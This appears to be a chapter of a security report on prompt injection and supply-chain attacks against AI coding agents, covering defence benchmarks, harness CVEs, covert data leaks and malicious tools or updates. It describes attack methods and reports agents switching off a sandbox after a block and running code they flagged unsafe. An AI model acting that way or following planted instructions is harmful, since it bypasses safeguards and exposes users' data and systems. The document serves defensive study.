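Attempts are also not independent when an attacker sends the same text to a thousand agents that run on the same model. They tend to succeed or fail together, so it is more likely that all of them fail, but also more likely that hundreds succeed on the same day. A defender who notices the first success may still be able to block the rest.

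### Training models and adding classifiers

Developers try to lower *p* in two main ways. The first is to train the model on examples in which a document or tool result contains a planted instruction, rewarding answers that carry out the user's task and ignore that instruction. The second is to add a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that labels text entering or leaving the main model as safe or unsafe. Software then blocks the text labeled unsafe. A classifier is easy to add because the main model doesn't change, but a strict one also blocks ordinary documents.

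*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks (attempts by users themselves to get forbidden output). The original evaluations of most of these defences found attack success rates near zero, but they used fixed lists of old attacks or automated attacks not adapted to the defence.

Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks instead. Their software generated candidate texts, scored how close each came to the attacker's goal, and used the scores to produce better candidates. They also ran a contest with more than 500 people. The table shows the results of the automated attacks on defences against prompt injection.

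| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classifiers | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and flags any tool call that recurs | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

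Meta SecAlign had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's standard attacks. The classifiers failed partly because many of the successful texts looked like routine office notes, such as a company policy about deleting a temporary file. Siu and colleagues' definition of an attack implies that a classifier can't reject such notes without also rejecting genuine ones.

The attackers in these experiments had plenty of computing power and, when attacking classifiers, could see the classifier's confidence score. Many criminals would have neither. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attacks. But the human contestants usually had less information than the automated search, and they collectively broke every scenario in a subset that both attempted, while the search broke 69%.

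The 96% for Meta SecAlign and the 0.5% for Opus 4.5 in the Gray Swan contest measure different things. The first is the success rate of attacks after a long search for wording that works, while the second is the success rate across all attempts, including failed drafts. A closer comparison to the 96% is the share of scenarios in which an attack eventually succeeded, which was 35% for Opus 4.5. By this measure, training had made the best models noticeably harder to attack by late 2025, but it had not stopped persistent attackers.

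Nasr and colleagues had pointed to a more promising kind of training, in which developers generate fresh attacks against the model as it trains instead of using a fixed collection. Only this kind of training had made image-recognition models meaningfully more robust. OpenAI now does something similar with GPT-Red, an automated attacker. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other, and then uses GPT-Red's attacks to train the models it releases.

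### Falling rates and the case for a permanent problem

Like David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, OpenAI doubted in December 2025 that prompt injection could be completely eliminated. Its own testers had found a new class of attacks on the agent in its Atlas browser. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025), the company retrained the agent's model and strengthened the safeguards around it, but warned that the threat was unlikely to disappear soon.

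Success rates have since fallen considerably. In OpenAI's tests with GPT-Red, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% against its September 2026 successor, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also gives results on 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its contests earlier in the year. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate fell from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra.

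Anthropic's models show a similar trend. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that 31.5% of attacks succeeded when Claude Opus 4.8 controlled a browser without added safeguards. With safeguards on, 0.5% succeeded, so most of the protection came from outside the model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no browser attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. On a broader Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, the success rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic describes a later model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust yet on the external benchmark.

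Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection. It criticised Anthropic for reporting this under a reassuring headline.

These rates also have limits as evidence. Gray Swan's selected attacks are a fixed collection, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked safe on that kind of test until CAISI wrote new attacks. Gray Swan has also given developers the successful attacks on their own models, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with those attacks. OpenAI's internal figure has a related weakness, because OpenAI used GPT-Red for both training and testing. Even the result of zero in 129 scenarios would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 2%, if those scenarios were a random sample of the situations an agent meets.

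David C's argument is compatible with the falling rates, because he is asking for a guarantee and training doesn't provide one. Lower rates still make attacks harder, which may be enough for an agent that can only draft replies for a person to check. The shop's agent would be riskier if it could publish changes directly to the live site. Even at a 0.21% success rate, 1,000 independent attempts would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, so the developer would also need limits that still hold after the model follows a stranger's instruction.

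## How text from a model becomes running code

When an attacker's text leads a model to output a tool call, the harness finds the function named in the call and runs it with the call's arguments. The arguments don't show whose text led to them. Any limit that still holds after the model has been misled must therefore be enforced between the model's output and the computer.

The harm an argument can do depends on the function that receives it. In the shop's bug fix, the tool that fetches an issue takes a number, so the harness can reject anything that isn't an integer. A tool that reads files takes a path, which could point outside the project. A search tool takes a phrase, which is harmless if the function compares it with stored text but dangerous if it pastes the phrase into a program. The shell tool takes a whole command, so its argument is code by design. An attacker who can run programs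 of their choice on someone else's machine has achieved remote code execution.

Text from a model becomes running code for three main reasons. The harness may treat the model's output as safe. A tool may check its arguments but parse some of them incorrectly, a flaw that programs had long before language models. The owner of a build pipeline may also give the agent secrets and run it unattended, so nobody can stop a bad tool call. Many real flaws have more than one of these causes.

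### A hotel search in Semantic Kernel

Microsoft (2026) described a flaw, CVE-2026-26030, in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building agents. The harness treated model output as trusted. Because the framework is a library of ready-made parts, a flaw in one part affects every agent that uses that part.

To demonstrate it, Microsoft's researchers built an agent that finds hotels. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls a search tool with "Paris" as the city. The tool first discards records for other cities, then ranks the rest by how close they are in meaning to the request. For the first step, Semantic Kernel inserted the city into a line of Python:

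```
lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'
```

This small function accepts a record if its city is Paris. Semantic Kernel assembled the function as text, then had Python evaluate it as code. The faulty assumption was that the model would always supply a city name. The model can supply any text, and someone who plants instructions in the agent's input can influence what it supplies. Only a pair of quotation marks separated the programmer's code from the model's value, and Semantic Kernel did nothing to keep the value inside them.

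The framework's developers had anticipated some of this danger. Before running a filter, their software checked that it was a single function of this kind, rejected it if it contained any name on a list of dangerous ones, and blocked its access to Python's built-in functions. The researchers got past all three measures. The list was incomplete, hostile code could fit inside a single function, and Python offers other ways to do what the developers had tried to prevent. With one prompt, the researchers opened the calculator on the machine running the agent, which is a common and harmless way to show that an attacker could have run something worse.

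Version 1.39.4 of the Python package fixes the flaw mainly with an allowlist of what a filter may contain. A filter may use comparisons, simple logic, arithmetic and fixed values, call only approved functions, and refer by name only to the record it is examining. The package also keeps a list of forbidden attributes as a further layer. An allowlist is safer than a blocklist because it rejects anything the programmers didn't think of. But the repaired tool still evaluates text as code. A function that simply compared the model's value with each record's city would need none of these checks, just as a parameterised query doesn't need a list of forbidden words.

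MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) classifies the flaw as code injection and gives it the maximum severity score, 10.0. That score applies only to agents whose search tool used the framework's in-memory store with the default filter. To exploit the flaw, an attacker also needed a way to influence the agent's input.

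Microsoft found a related flaw, CVE-2026-25592, in the .NET version of Semantic Kernel. The framework can run an agent's code in an isolated cloud session, and a helper function copies files from there to the machine that hosts the agent. A programmer had accidentally marked this helper as a tool, so the model could call it and choose where on the host to save a file. An attacker could use this to place a program where Windows would start it at the next sign-in. Version 1.71.0 removed the marking and added a check on file paths for developers who call the function themselves.

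Neither repair changed the model. Microsoft's general rule is that "any tool parameter the model can influence must be treated as attacker-controlled input".

### Checks that misread a command

A harness can follow that rule and still fail if its check is wrong. Claude Code restricts where shell commands may write files, but its check mishandled a certain combination of two standard commands, so an attacker could bypass the restriction. OSV's *Claude Code Vulnerable to Command Injection via Piped sed Command* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates the flaw's severity 7.7, or high.

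Slides from the Asian event of Black Hat, a series of security conferences, list at least 21 command-injection flaws in coding agents, including four in Claude Code, four in Amazon's Kiro and three in Cursor (Black Hat, 2026). Such flaws are easy to create because shell commands are written in a small programming language, and any check on a command has to interpret it exactly as the shell will. Many everyday programs can also start other programs, so a list of safe commands may allow more than its writer intended.

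An assistant for resolving GitHub issues had both problems when a team from IBM Research attacked it in 2025. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes this penetration test (an authorised attack meant to find weaknesses) and one on a second product. Both products were proprietary, and the team wanted to know whether companies' stricter coding standards and reviews had made such agents safer than open-source ones.

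The GitHub assistant did much the same job as the shop's agent. When a project's owner tagged an issue, one or more agents located the faulty code, and others could then propose an edit. The assistant could run only approved commands, which its developers chose partly because agents often used them in benchmark tests. Some of these commands had lesser-known features that could start any program. The software also didn't check its list of forbidden commands once it had found an approved command, so a forbidden command could run if it was combined with an approved one. As a result, a stranger who could only write issues could run code on the company's servers. From there, the testers reached cloud storage holding copies of other projects that used the assistant.

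The developers had relied on three things besides the command lists:

- Consent. They told the testers that an owner who tags an issue is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But GitHub's formatting lets a writer include text that the agent reads and the owner can't see on the page.
- Existing cloud security. The servers had safely hosted other applications, but those did not write and run new code in response to strangers' text.
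- Existing monitoring. It did not flag the attack because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service, not an outside address.

The testers could also corrupt the assistant's advice without escaping any restrictions. When an error report in an issue didn't match the project's code, the assistant often treated the report as correct. An attacker could therefore steer the proposed fix by inventing an error, and better command checking wouldn't prevent that.

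The other product was a platform where customers built their own agents. Customers could write new tools in Python and run them from a debugging page without involving a model. The company imposed few restrictions because it regarded the platform as a playground and expected customers to add safeguards before serious use. The testers gained control of the container, the partly isolated environment in which the tools ran. They found unrestricted outbound connections, leftover certificates and internal addresses, and files that persisted between sessions, which could have exposed one customer's data to another. When they asked the model to write code that would open a connection to their own server, it identified the code as potentially unsafe but still wrote and ran it.

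Here the malicious customer had permission to run code, and the flaw was in how the company hosted that code. A hosting company without any AI could make the same mistake. Two tests can't show how common these weaknesses are in proprietary agents, but they show that internal review can miss basic ones. The testers had access to the GitHub assistant's source code, which many attackers wouldn't have, though Eykholt and colleagues say this access only saved time.

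### Agents in their makers' own pipelines

Elad Meged of Novee Security attacked the coding agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in unattended build pipelines. He used the companies' own GitHub projects with default configurations, so the companies couldn't blame a customer's settings. Underhill (2026) reported in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* that a stranger could start the attacks with a single GitHub issue. Meged presented the full attacks at Black Hat USA in August 2026, according to Witts (2026) in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*.

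Meged found three flaws in Claude Code's GitHub Action, each after Anthropic had fixed the previous one. Claude Code ran 23 checks on shell commands, but the checks treated one option of the version-control program git as harmless text. Git interpreted that option as the location of a program to run, so Meged could run any code. In response, Anthropic removed the agent's general access to the shell. Meged then obtained secrets through commands that Claude Code approved automatically because they only read data.

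The last of the three flaws, CVE-2026-54316, could let an attacker steal secrets. Claude Code's web-fetching tool could visit certain sites without asking permission, including Hugging Face, where anyone can publish AI models. OSV's *Claude Code* (2026) explains that the approval covered every page on the site, even an attacker's. Hugging Face counts requests for some files as downloads, so a misled agent could encode a secret in its pattern of requests, and the attacker could decode it from the public download counts. Version 2.1.163 fixed the flaw.

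Some press coverage confuses these flaws. Underhill's summary lists CVE-2026-54316 as Anthropic's response to remote code execution, but the CVE record describes only a data leak. SC Media correctly treats the leak as a separate, later flaw. Nixpkgs security tracker's *Claude Code* rates the leak 6.0 (medium), while sec-certs' *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) lists it as critical. The medium rating fits the record better, since the flaw lets an attacker steal data but not alter anything.

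When Google's agent, Gemini CLI, ran unattended, it automatically loaded settings from the folder of the project it was working on, according to Google's advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *Gemini CLI*. A malicious settings file could therefore run code on the host machine before the agent's sandbox had started, a flaw that MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) describes under CVE-2026-12537. Meged's talk covered another weakness in unattended runs. Google had removed secrets from the process that ran the agent's commands, but that process could still read them from the process that had started it.

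CVE-2026-12537, a flaw in Google's Gemini CLI and its GitHub Action, has a severity score of 10.0 on CVSS version 4.0. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also lists a score of 7.8 on the older version 3. When the record appeared in June, the US agency CISA marked it as having no known exploitation. Google fixed the flaw in version 0.39.1 of Gemini CLI and version 0.1.22 of the GitHub Action. It also removed an unsafe default by changing how unattended runs decide which folders to trust, though this could break customers' existing pipelines.

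In OpenAI's project, Codex ran twice on the same copy of the files. The first run handled the stranger's issue with few privileges, but it could write to AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions. The second run had more privileges and loaded that file as trusted. OpenAI split the work into isolated jobs and documented the file as untrusted input. Underhill reports no CVE or severity score, and he passes on the researchers' warning that other organisations with similar multi-stage pipelines may still be exposed. Updating Codex alone wouldn't separate the stages of a customer's own pipeline.

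Meged sees the same mistake in all three products. Software labels something safe at one stage, and a later component relies on that label while using greater powers than the original decision took into account. He advises security teams to find every such label and trace which components rely on it. Witts reports that all the flaws had patches by the time of the talk.

### Browsers inside coding tools

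Many coding tools now include a browser that lets an agent preview a website it is building or read documentation. On 29 October 2026 the company Forever Security published flaws in five of these browsers, under the name EMBRACE. An ordinary browser treats any page as potentially hostile. It doesn't let a page run commands on the computer or choose what the address bar displays, and it doesn't let a local file read other files. Zorz (2026) explains in *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* that the toolmakers had loosened their browsers' restrictions to make them useful to agents, and that each of the five broke one of these rules.

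The table combines his account with that of Cornelißen (2026), in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*.

| Tool | What a hostile page or file could do | Status at the end of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Pass the agent a command, which ran after the user pressed Enter once | Fixed on 1 October, without an advisory |
| GitHub Copilot | Show a false web address to the user and the agent | Fixed on 13 October, before the researchers reported it |
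| OpenAI Codex | Read files anywhere on the computer | Not fixed; OpenAI said it was working on a solution |
| Microsoft VS Code | Read files anywhere on the computer | Not fixed; Microsoft had declined the report |
| Claude Desktop | Read files anywhere on the computer | Anthropic declined one report and accepted another; no fix announced |

VS Code and Claude Desktop tried to confine a local page to its project folder, but the check didn't cover scripts that the page started in the background. Codex had no folder check. In all three, the user had to open a local page from a malicious project. The agent could make that more likely by offering a link to the page while setting up the project. Ordinary browser code, rather than the agent, then read the files.

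Microsoft and Anthropic declined Forever Security's reports because their tools ask developers whether they trust a project before opening it fully. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, replied that the tools are useless without that trust, so "everyone just hits 'Trust'". Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents, as Cornelißen notes, so it has an interest in the dispute. The companies' position has some merit, because a trusted project's tests can already read the developer's files when they run. But someone who opens a report in a preview window hasn't knowingly started a program, and an ordinary browser would have protected them.

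Cursor's flaw depended much more on the model. The hostile page displayed a harmless-looking button and hid a command for the agent behind it. Cursor's sandbox blocked the agent's first attempt to run the command. The agent then retried with the sandbox off, although the page contained no instruction to do so. The researchers found that the attack's success varied with the model powering the agent.

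### Familiar bugs or a new class

Eykholt and colleagues argue that many agent vulnerabilities are weaknesses long known from earlier systems. Most of the cases above support this. Evaluating untrusted text as code, checking file paths badly and leaving keys where an untrusted program can read them are all old mistakes. The known repairs also worked, without requiring a better model. The companies replaced blocklists with allowlists, hid functions from the model and put untrusted work in separate jobs.

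This reading doesn't explain well why people who expected attacks kept missing them. Semantic Kernel's developers had written a validator, and Anthropic had 23 checks. But a model can pass a stranger's words, sometimes rephrased or translated, as an argument to any tool it may call. The city in the hotel search might come from the user, a hotel's description or an email. Strangers can therefore supply input to every one of these tools, including functions that programmers wrote years ago for trusted callers.

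The Hacker News (2025) reported more than 30 flaws in AI coding tools. Many of them let attackers exploit long-standing features of code editors once an agent could operate those features. The argument for calling the problem new is that a stranger's text can now trigger these features, even though the features themselves haven't changed.

The leak through Hugging Face is harder to describe as an ordinary injection bug, because no program ran data as code. Claude Code read material it had access to and visited a site it was allowed to visit. Security specialists have long called this kind of leak a covert channel, and narrowing the approval closed this one. Because the model could follow a written plan, an attacker could get it to combine two permitted actions without running any program of their own on the machine.

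Cursor's agent went further and found its own way around a refusal. When a command is blocked, a conventional installer stops or follows instructions its programmer wrote for that case, but an agent may try something nobody planned. It may do so with one model but not another, and a scanner that checks only the harness's version number can't detect that difference.

Eykholt and colleagues examined the February 2026 code of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that usually runs with its user's full rights. By default, its main session ran outside any sandbox, and the assistant could edit its own program and settings. In theory, planted text could lead it to switch off its protections. The researchers accept that some risks come with the agent's purpose. They attribute this one to its power to act as the user, so they don't expect an ordinary bug fix to remove it.

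Treating these flaws as familiar software bugs therefore works best where a tool has more power than it needs. A hotel search only needs to compare names, so its programmers can remove its ability to run code without making the search less useful. A coding agent's shell tool, however, has to run code. Its developers can fix a check that misreads commands, but a command the check reads correctly may still be one that an attacker wanted the agent to run. Microsoft advises companies to monitor the host machine as well as the model, looking for signs such as an agent suddenly opening command lines or saving scripts where the computer will start them automatically.

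## Tools, plug-ins and updates from outside suppliers

A malicious supplier can harm an agent's user through the text that the model reads or through the tool's code. In an attack called tool poisoning, the supplier hides instructions to the model in the tool's description. For example, the supplier might instruct the model to read a file of passwords before using the tool and not to tell the user. The tool's code can read the same file without the model's help.

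If the MCP server that fetches issue 214 runs on the shop developer's laptop, a malicious version could return the correct text of the issue and also send the developer's keys to a stranger. The model would output the same call as before, and the call would pass the harness's rules. A classifier that looks for planted instructions would find nothing. Training the model to resist such instructions wouldn't help either, because the theft doesn't depend on the model's output. The operating system would allow the theft because the server runs under the developer's account. A server on the supplier's computers couldn't read the laptop's files, but it could misuse anything the agent sends it, including access tokens.

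A skill combines written instructions with scripts, and attackers can use both to do harm, but they tend to choose one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, examined 157 malicious skills and found that those that stole credentials through code were less likely to also manipulate the agent through written instructions.

### What suppliers publish

Anyone can publish a server in the official MCP registry, where an agent's software looks up servers by name. In August 2026, Kraishan (2026, *Same Name, Different Server*) downloaded code for 14,353 of the registry's 21,643 servers and searched it for 31 patterns that suggest a weakness. The search flagged high-severity weaknesses in 11.1% of the servers searched. After checking a sample of the flags by hand, Kraishan lowered the estimate to about 7.6%. Most of these servers accepted network connections without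 proper authentication, an ordinary configuration mistake. The search found no tool poisoning. It would have missed disguised cases, but blatant ones must be rare in the registry.

Honest suppliers also publish tools with exploitable flaws. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started with 119 CVE records and kept 24 after discarding those in which "MCP" meant something else or that failed other checks. Most were familiar kinds of flaw, such as command injection and badly checked file paths. Public records lag behind what researchers know. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reported that Alt Security had found dozens of flaws in software built on MCP, including software from Amazon Web Services. Suppliers had fixed the five flaws that Alt Security made public, but many of the others still had no fix in late November. Despite the headline,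 the researchers did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems.

Published estimates of the share of skills that are risky or malicious range from one in four to fewer than one in a thousand, depending on what the researchers counted. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) counted risky patterns, which can result from carelessness as well as malice. In *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), Pandey, Singh and colleagues had a model read each skill's files and score them for signs of malicious intent. Liu and colleagues ran suspicious skills and observed their behavior. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) combined an automated detector with human review of some of the skills it flagged.

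| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 skills, December 2025 | About a quarter had a risky pattern; 5.2% had a high-severity finding |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills from two registries, January 2026 | 157 confirmed malicious (0.16%) |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 skills from three marketplaces | 82 with a concealed malicious purpose (0.06%) |
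| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, July and August 2026 | About 5% scored as malicious or suspicious |

Liu and colleagues' first scan flagged 4,287 skills. They ran these in isolated containers baited with fake passwords, where 762 did something suspicious, and two reviewers confirmed 157. The 157 is a minimum, because the researchers didn't run skills that the scan hadn't flagged and ran each of the others for at most a minute. Pandey and colleagues' 5% could be too high, because they have not yet measured how many of their verdicts are false alarms.

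The number of malicious skills is also a poor guide to the number of attackers. A single attacker made 54.1% of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues identified, mostly by imitating known brands. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from the marketplace ClawHub and traced most of them to a few large campaigns. In 607 of them, a harmless-looking task required the user or agent to first install other software, which was the malware. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills in an earlier snapshot of the same marketplace, counting each republished copy separately.

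### Choosing and approving a tool

OpenAI released a model called Privacy Filter that finds and removes personal information on the user's own computer. Someone then copied its description and functions into another repository on Hugging Face and added code that loaded an information stealer. The malware was real, and strangers could download it until the copy was taken down. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SINGED*, cite this incident as the inspiration for their experiments. The experiments used harmless stand-ins in a sealed environment to measure how often an agent would choose such a copy, which the incident alone doesn't show.

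Xu and colleagues gave agents ordinary tasks, such as redacting a document or extracting an archive, and offered three similarly named programs for each. All three produced the same correct output, but one also did something the task didn't call for, such as sending a message to a test address. In the main experiment, agents ran that program in 27 of the 60 trials where it was listed first and in none of those where it was listed second or third. Every output was correct, so a user who checked only the results would not have noticed the extra action.

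The agents could have read all the code beforehand. When the researchers required the agents to compare the three programs before choosing, the agents stopped running the harmful one if the line that revealed the harm was in its main file. They still sometimes missed a line in another file that the program loaded. Seven models never ran the harmful program when a harmless one was available, but ran it in 55 of 175 trials when it was the only option. A developer who gives an agent only one tool therefore can't rely on the agent to reject it if it is harmful.

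A server's popularity is not much help in judging its security. Kraishan found almost no correlation between the number of GitHub stars a server's project had and the number of weaknesses in its code.

The next check is the user's approval, which for a skill may amount to copying a folder into place. A skill's author can list the tools it uses. Pandey and colleagues explain that this list pre-approves those tools, although it looks like a request for permission. They add that in at least one major agent, the list removes the prompts for those tools while leaving every other tool available. Only 770 of 6,061 skills had such a list, and 59% of the lists understated what the skill could do. About half of all the skills they examined showed signs of being able to run shell commands.

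A prompt to approve a tool call shows what the model will send to the tool, but not what the tool's code will do with it.

### Changes after approval

A tool that was harmless when the user approved it can change later. Security researchers call it a rug pull when a supplier gains users' trust and then deliberately makes the tool harmful. The supplier can rewrite the tool's description, replace its code or send requests to a different server. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a threat catalogue from March, MCP software did not alert users when a tool's definition changed.

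Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 registry servers that had more than one. In 40.6% of them, something, usually the description, changed while the identifier stayed the same, and 4.2% kept their name but moved to a different internet host. The two groups overlap. Kraishan considers most of these moves routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a supplier's move to a new host from an attacker's takeover. The registry also doesn't record tool definitions, so nobody can use it to check whether a tool's instructions to the model have changed.

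Updates made without malicious intent can also cause harm. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives an example from GitHub's MCP server. If a call to create a repository left out the privacy setting, version 1.3 made the repository public, while version 1.4 made it private. An agent that prepared the call for version 1.4 could publish private code if the call reached a machine still running version 1.3. Both versions accept the call, so the user would see no error.

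A tool's behavior can change without a new version. *ProbeID* (2026) sent the same test requests to tools on 16 MCP servers over 77 days. Seven tools began giving different answers, although every server's recorded version stayed the same. A tool can rely on an online service, and the operator can change that service without touching the tool's code, so pinning the tool to one version doesn't prevent such changes. In a simulated rug pull, rechecking tools against their original answers cut the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%.

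### A test of malicious updates

In November 2026, Kan, Luo and colleagues tested what happens when a trusted tool receives a malicious update in *Beyond Prompt Injection*. They wrote a harmless tool that tidied text formatting, and a code scanner approved it. Then they installed an update that kept the tool's name and description and did the same job, but also took one unauthorised action. Depending on the test, it sent a file of fake credentials to a test server, placed an order through a test service or overwrote a research note.

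The researchers ran the attack in seven harnesses: Gemini CLI, Codex CLI, Claude Code, DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode, Pi and Goose. They used GLM, Qwen and DeepSeek models instead of the ones that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic supply. They also tried tools that calculated statistics from a table and created calendar files. Overall, the unauthorised action succeeded 97.6% of the time, and the agent completed the user's task 95.9% of the time. The researchers counted a success only if they had evidence from the test server, the test service or the altered file.

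For comparison, other updates left the harmful action out of the tool's normal code and instead changed its description to include a request that the model make an extra call. These succeeded only 20.2% of the time in the main test. The harness made a large difference even with the same model. The agent made an extra call in 297 of 300 tasks in Claude Code but made none in OpenCode.

The 97.6% success rate is high because a tool's code runs whenever the agent calls the tool, so the attack fails mainly when the call fails. In one set of tests with the table tool, 33 calls contained badly formatted data, and the tool neither computed the statistics nor carried out the attack. The rate doesn't measure how often real suppliers send out malicious updates, because the researchers wrote the tools and installed the updates themselves.

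More importantly, all seven harnesses could run the new code without examining it, under permissions the user had granted to the old code. Some asked the user to confirm each call but did not check what had changed. Even the scan of the first version was not a standard feature of the harnesses; the researchers had added it. When the researchers submitted the malicious version first, the scanner blocked it in all 105 rounds.

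Kan and colleagues then tried three ways of checking the update itself. The simplest compared the new file with the old one and rejected updates that differed too much. A setting strict enough to reject all three malicious updates also rejected 22 of 40 legitimate ones, including every update that added a feature.

Having a model review the new code worked better, rejecting 98.3% of the malicious updates when the code was readable. The researchers then scrambled the code, as some companies do to protect their intellectual property, and the attack succeeded 85% of the time despite the review. A stricter scanner, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, rejected all three scrambled malicious updates but also all 20 scrambled legitimate ones. A company could reasonably accept losing legitimate updates and refuse any tool whose code it can't read.

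The third check ran each tool in an isolated environment and recorded what it did. It caught the malicious update, scrambled or not, in all 30 trials and raised no false alarms in 30 trials of the harmless version. But it missed an update designed to stay inactive in the test environment. Kan and colleagues also object to the cost of running enough trials to cover more conditions. In their test with long documents, a trial took about two minutes and cost less than one US cent in model fees. For most companies, the cost should therefore matter less than the gaps in coverage.

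### A pin that four agents did not check

Marketplaces could already guard against unreviewed updates by pinning a plug-in (an add-on that a user installs into an agent) to one reviewed version of its code. The pin is a commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies an exact snapshot of the code. If the plug-in's owner changes the code, the agent should keep installing the pinned snapshot until the marketplace approves a new one.

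*Plugin4Shell*, published by the security company AIR on 17 September 2026, describes how this protection failed in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The agents requested the pinned snapshot but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled the repository of an installed plug-in could therefore make the agent install different code while it still reported the pinned version. The user didn't have to click anything, and the code would run with the user's own access to files and company systems.

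The fix is a single check in which the agent compares the installed code with the pin and stops if they differ. Constantin (2026) reported in *Plugin4Shell* that Anthropic had fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot by 21 September, and Google said it would not fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. AIR sells a competing marketplace that it describes as unaffected, so it benefits from doubts about the others. Its main technical point still holds. A marketplace can't fully guarantee that the agent respects the pin, because the agent installs the code.

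### What each safeguard proves

Signing, pinning, registry review and renewed approval answer different questions about a tool.

| Safeguard | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | The holder of the publisher's key signed this file, and nobody has altered it since | Whether the publisher is honest and the code is safe |
| Build record | Which source code and build process produced the file | Whether that source code is safe |
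| Pin to exact code, checked at installation | The installed code is the code that someone chose | Whether anyone reviewed it well, and what any online service behind it does |
| Registry review | A reviewer or scanner accepted one version | Later versions, and anything the review missed |
| Renewed approval | Someone had a chance to refuse the change | Whether that person understood it |

A signature can reveal that an impostor has replaced a maintainer's file, but it doesn't protect users when the maintainer is the attacker. Kan and colleagues recount how a maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression library used in many Linux systems, spent about two years earning trust before adding a backdoor. Signatures also don't help users who pick the wrong supplier, since the publisher of a look-alike tool can sign it with their own key.

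Pinning a tool to one version blocks good updates as well as bad ones. If the supplier fixes a security flaw, users with the pinned version keep the flaw until someone approves the new release. The pin also has to cover the tool's dependencies, the outside packages it loads, because changes to them can alter the tool's behaviour even when its main file stays the same. If a tool runs on the supplier's computers, the user can pin only its address and description, because the supplier controls the code.

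Kraishan wants the registry to record tool definitions and show users what has changed between versions, and wants a move to a new host to require fresh consent. Prompting users about every change would be less useful, because about half of the servers with several versions changed something the registry records, and users may stop reading constant prompts. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed an MCP registry for 89 days, reports that rechecking only the tools that have changed before isn't enough. It proposes tying each approval to the exact content the user approved and checking every tool at regular intervals.

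The shop's developer could similarly approve one exact copy of the issue-fetching server and its dependencies, and require a new review before running any copy that differs. The first copy could still be malicious, or the reviewer could miss something in a later one. Kan and colleagues therefore also recommend blocking a running tool from doing anything outside its declared function, so that a server meant to fetch issues could not open the developer's keys.

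## Permissions and the separation of instructions from data

Least privilege is the rule that a program should have only the access its task needs. It limits what a misled agent can do, though it doesn't stop a stranger's text from misleading the model. In the bug fix, the developer can apply it to the agent's credentials, its tools and the arguments it may pass to those tools.

A credential can cover one project and expire when the session ends, which leaves a thief little time to use it. A tool that only runs the project's tests allows fewer actions than a shell. Permission rules can also check a call's arguments as well as the tool's name, so they can allow a push to a new branch but refuse a push to the main one.

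| Step | Broad permission | Narrower permission | Harm that remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the issue | The developer's own GitHub login | A short-lived token that reads issues in one project | Text in the issue misleads the model |
| Edit the code | Write to any file in the account | Write to `ratings.py` and its tests | A harmful edit to those files |
| Run the tests | Any shell command | One tool that starts the test program | The tests run the harmful edit |
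| Propose the fix | Push to any branch | Push to one new branch | A bad proposal for a person to catch |

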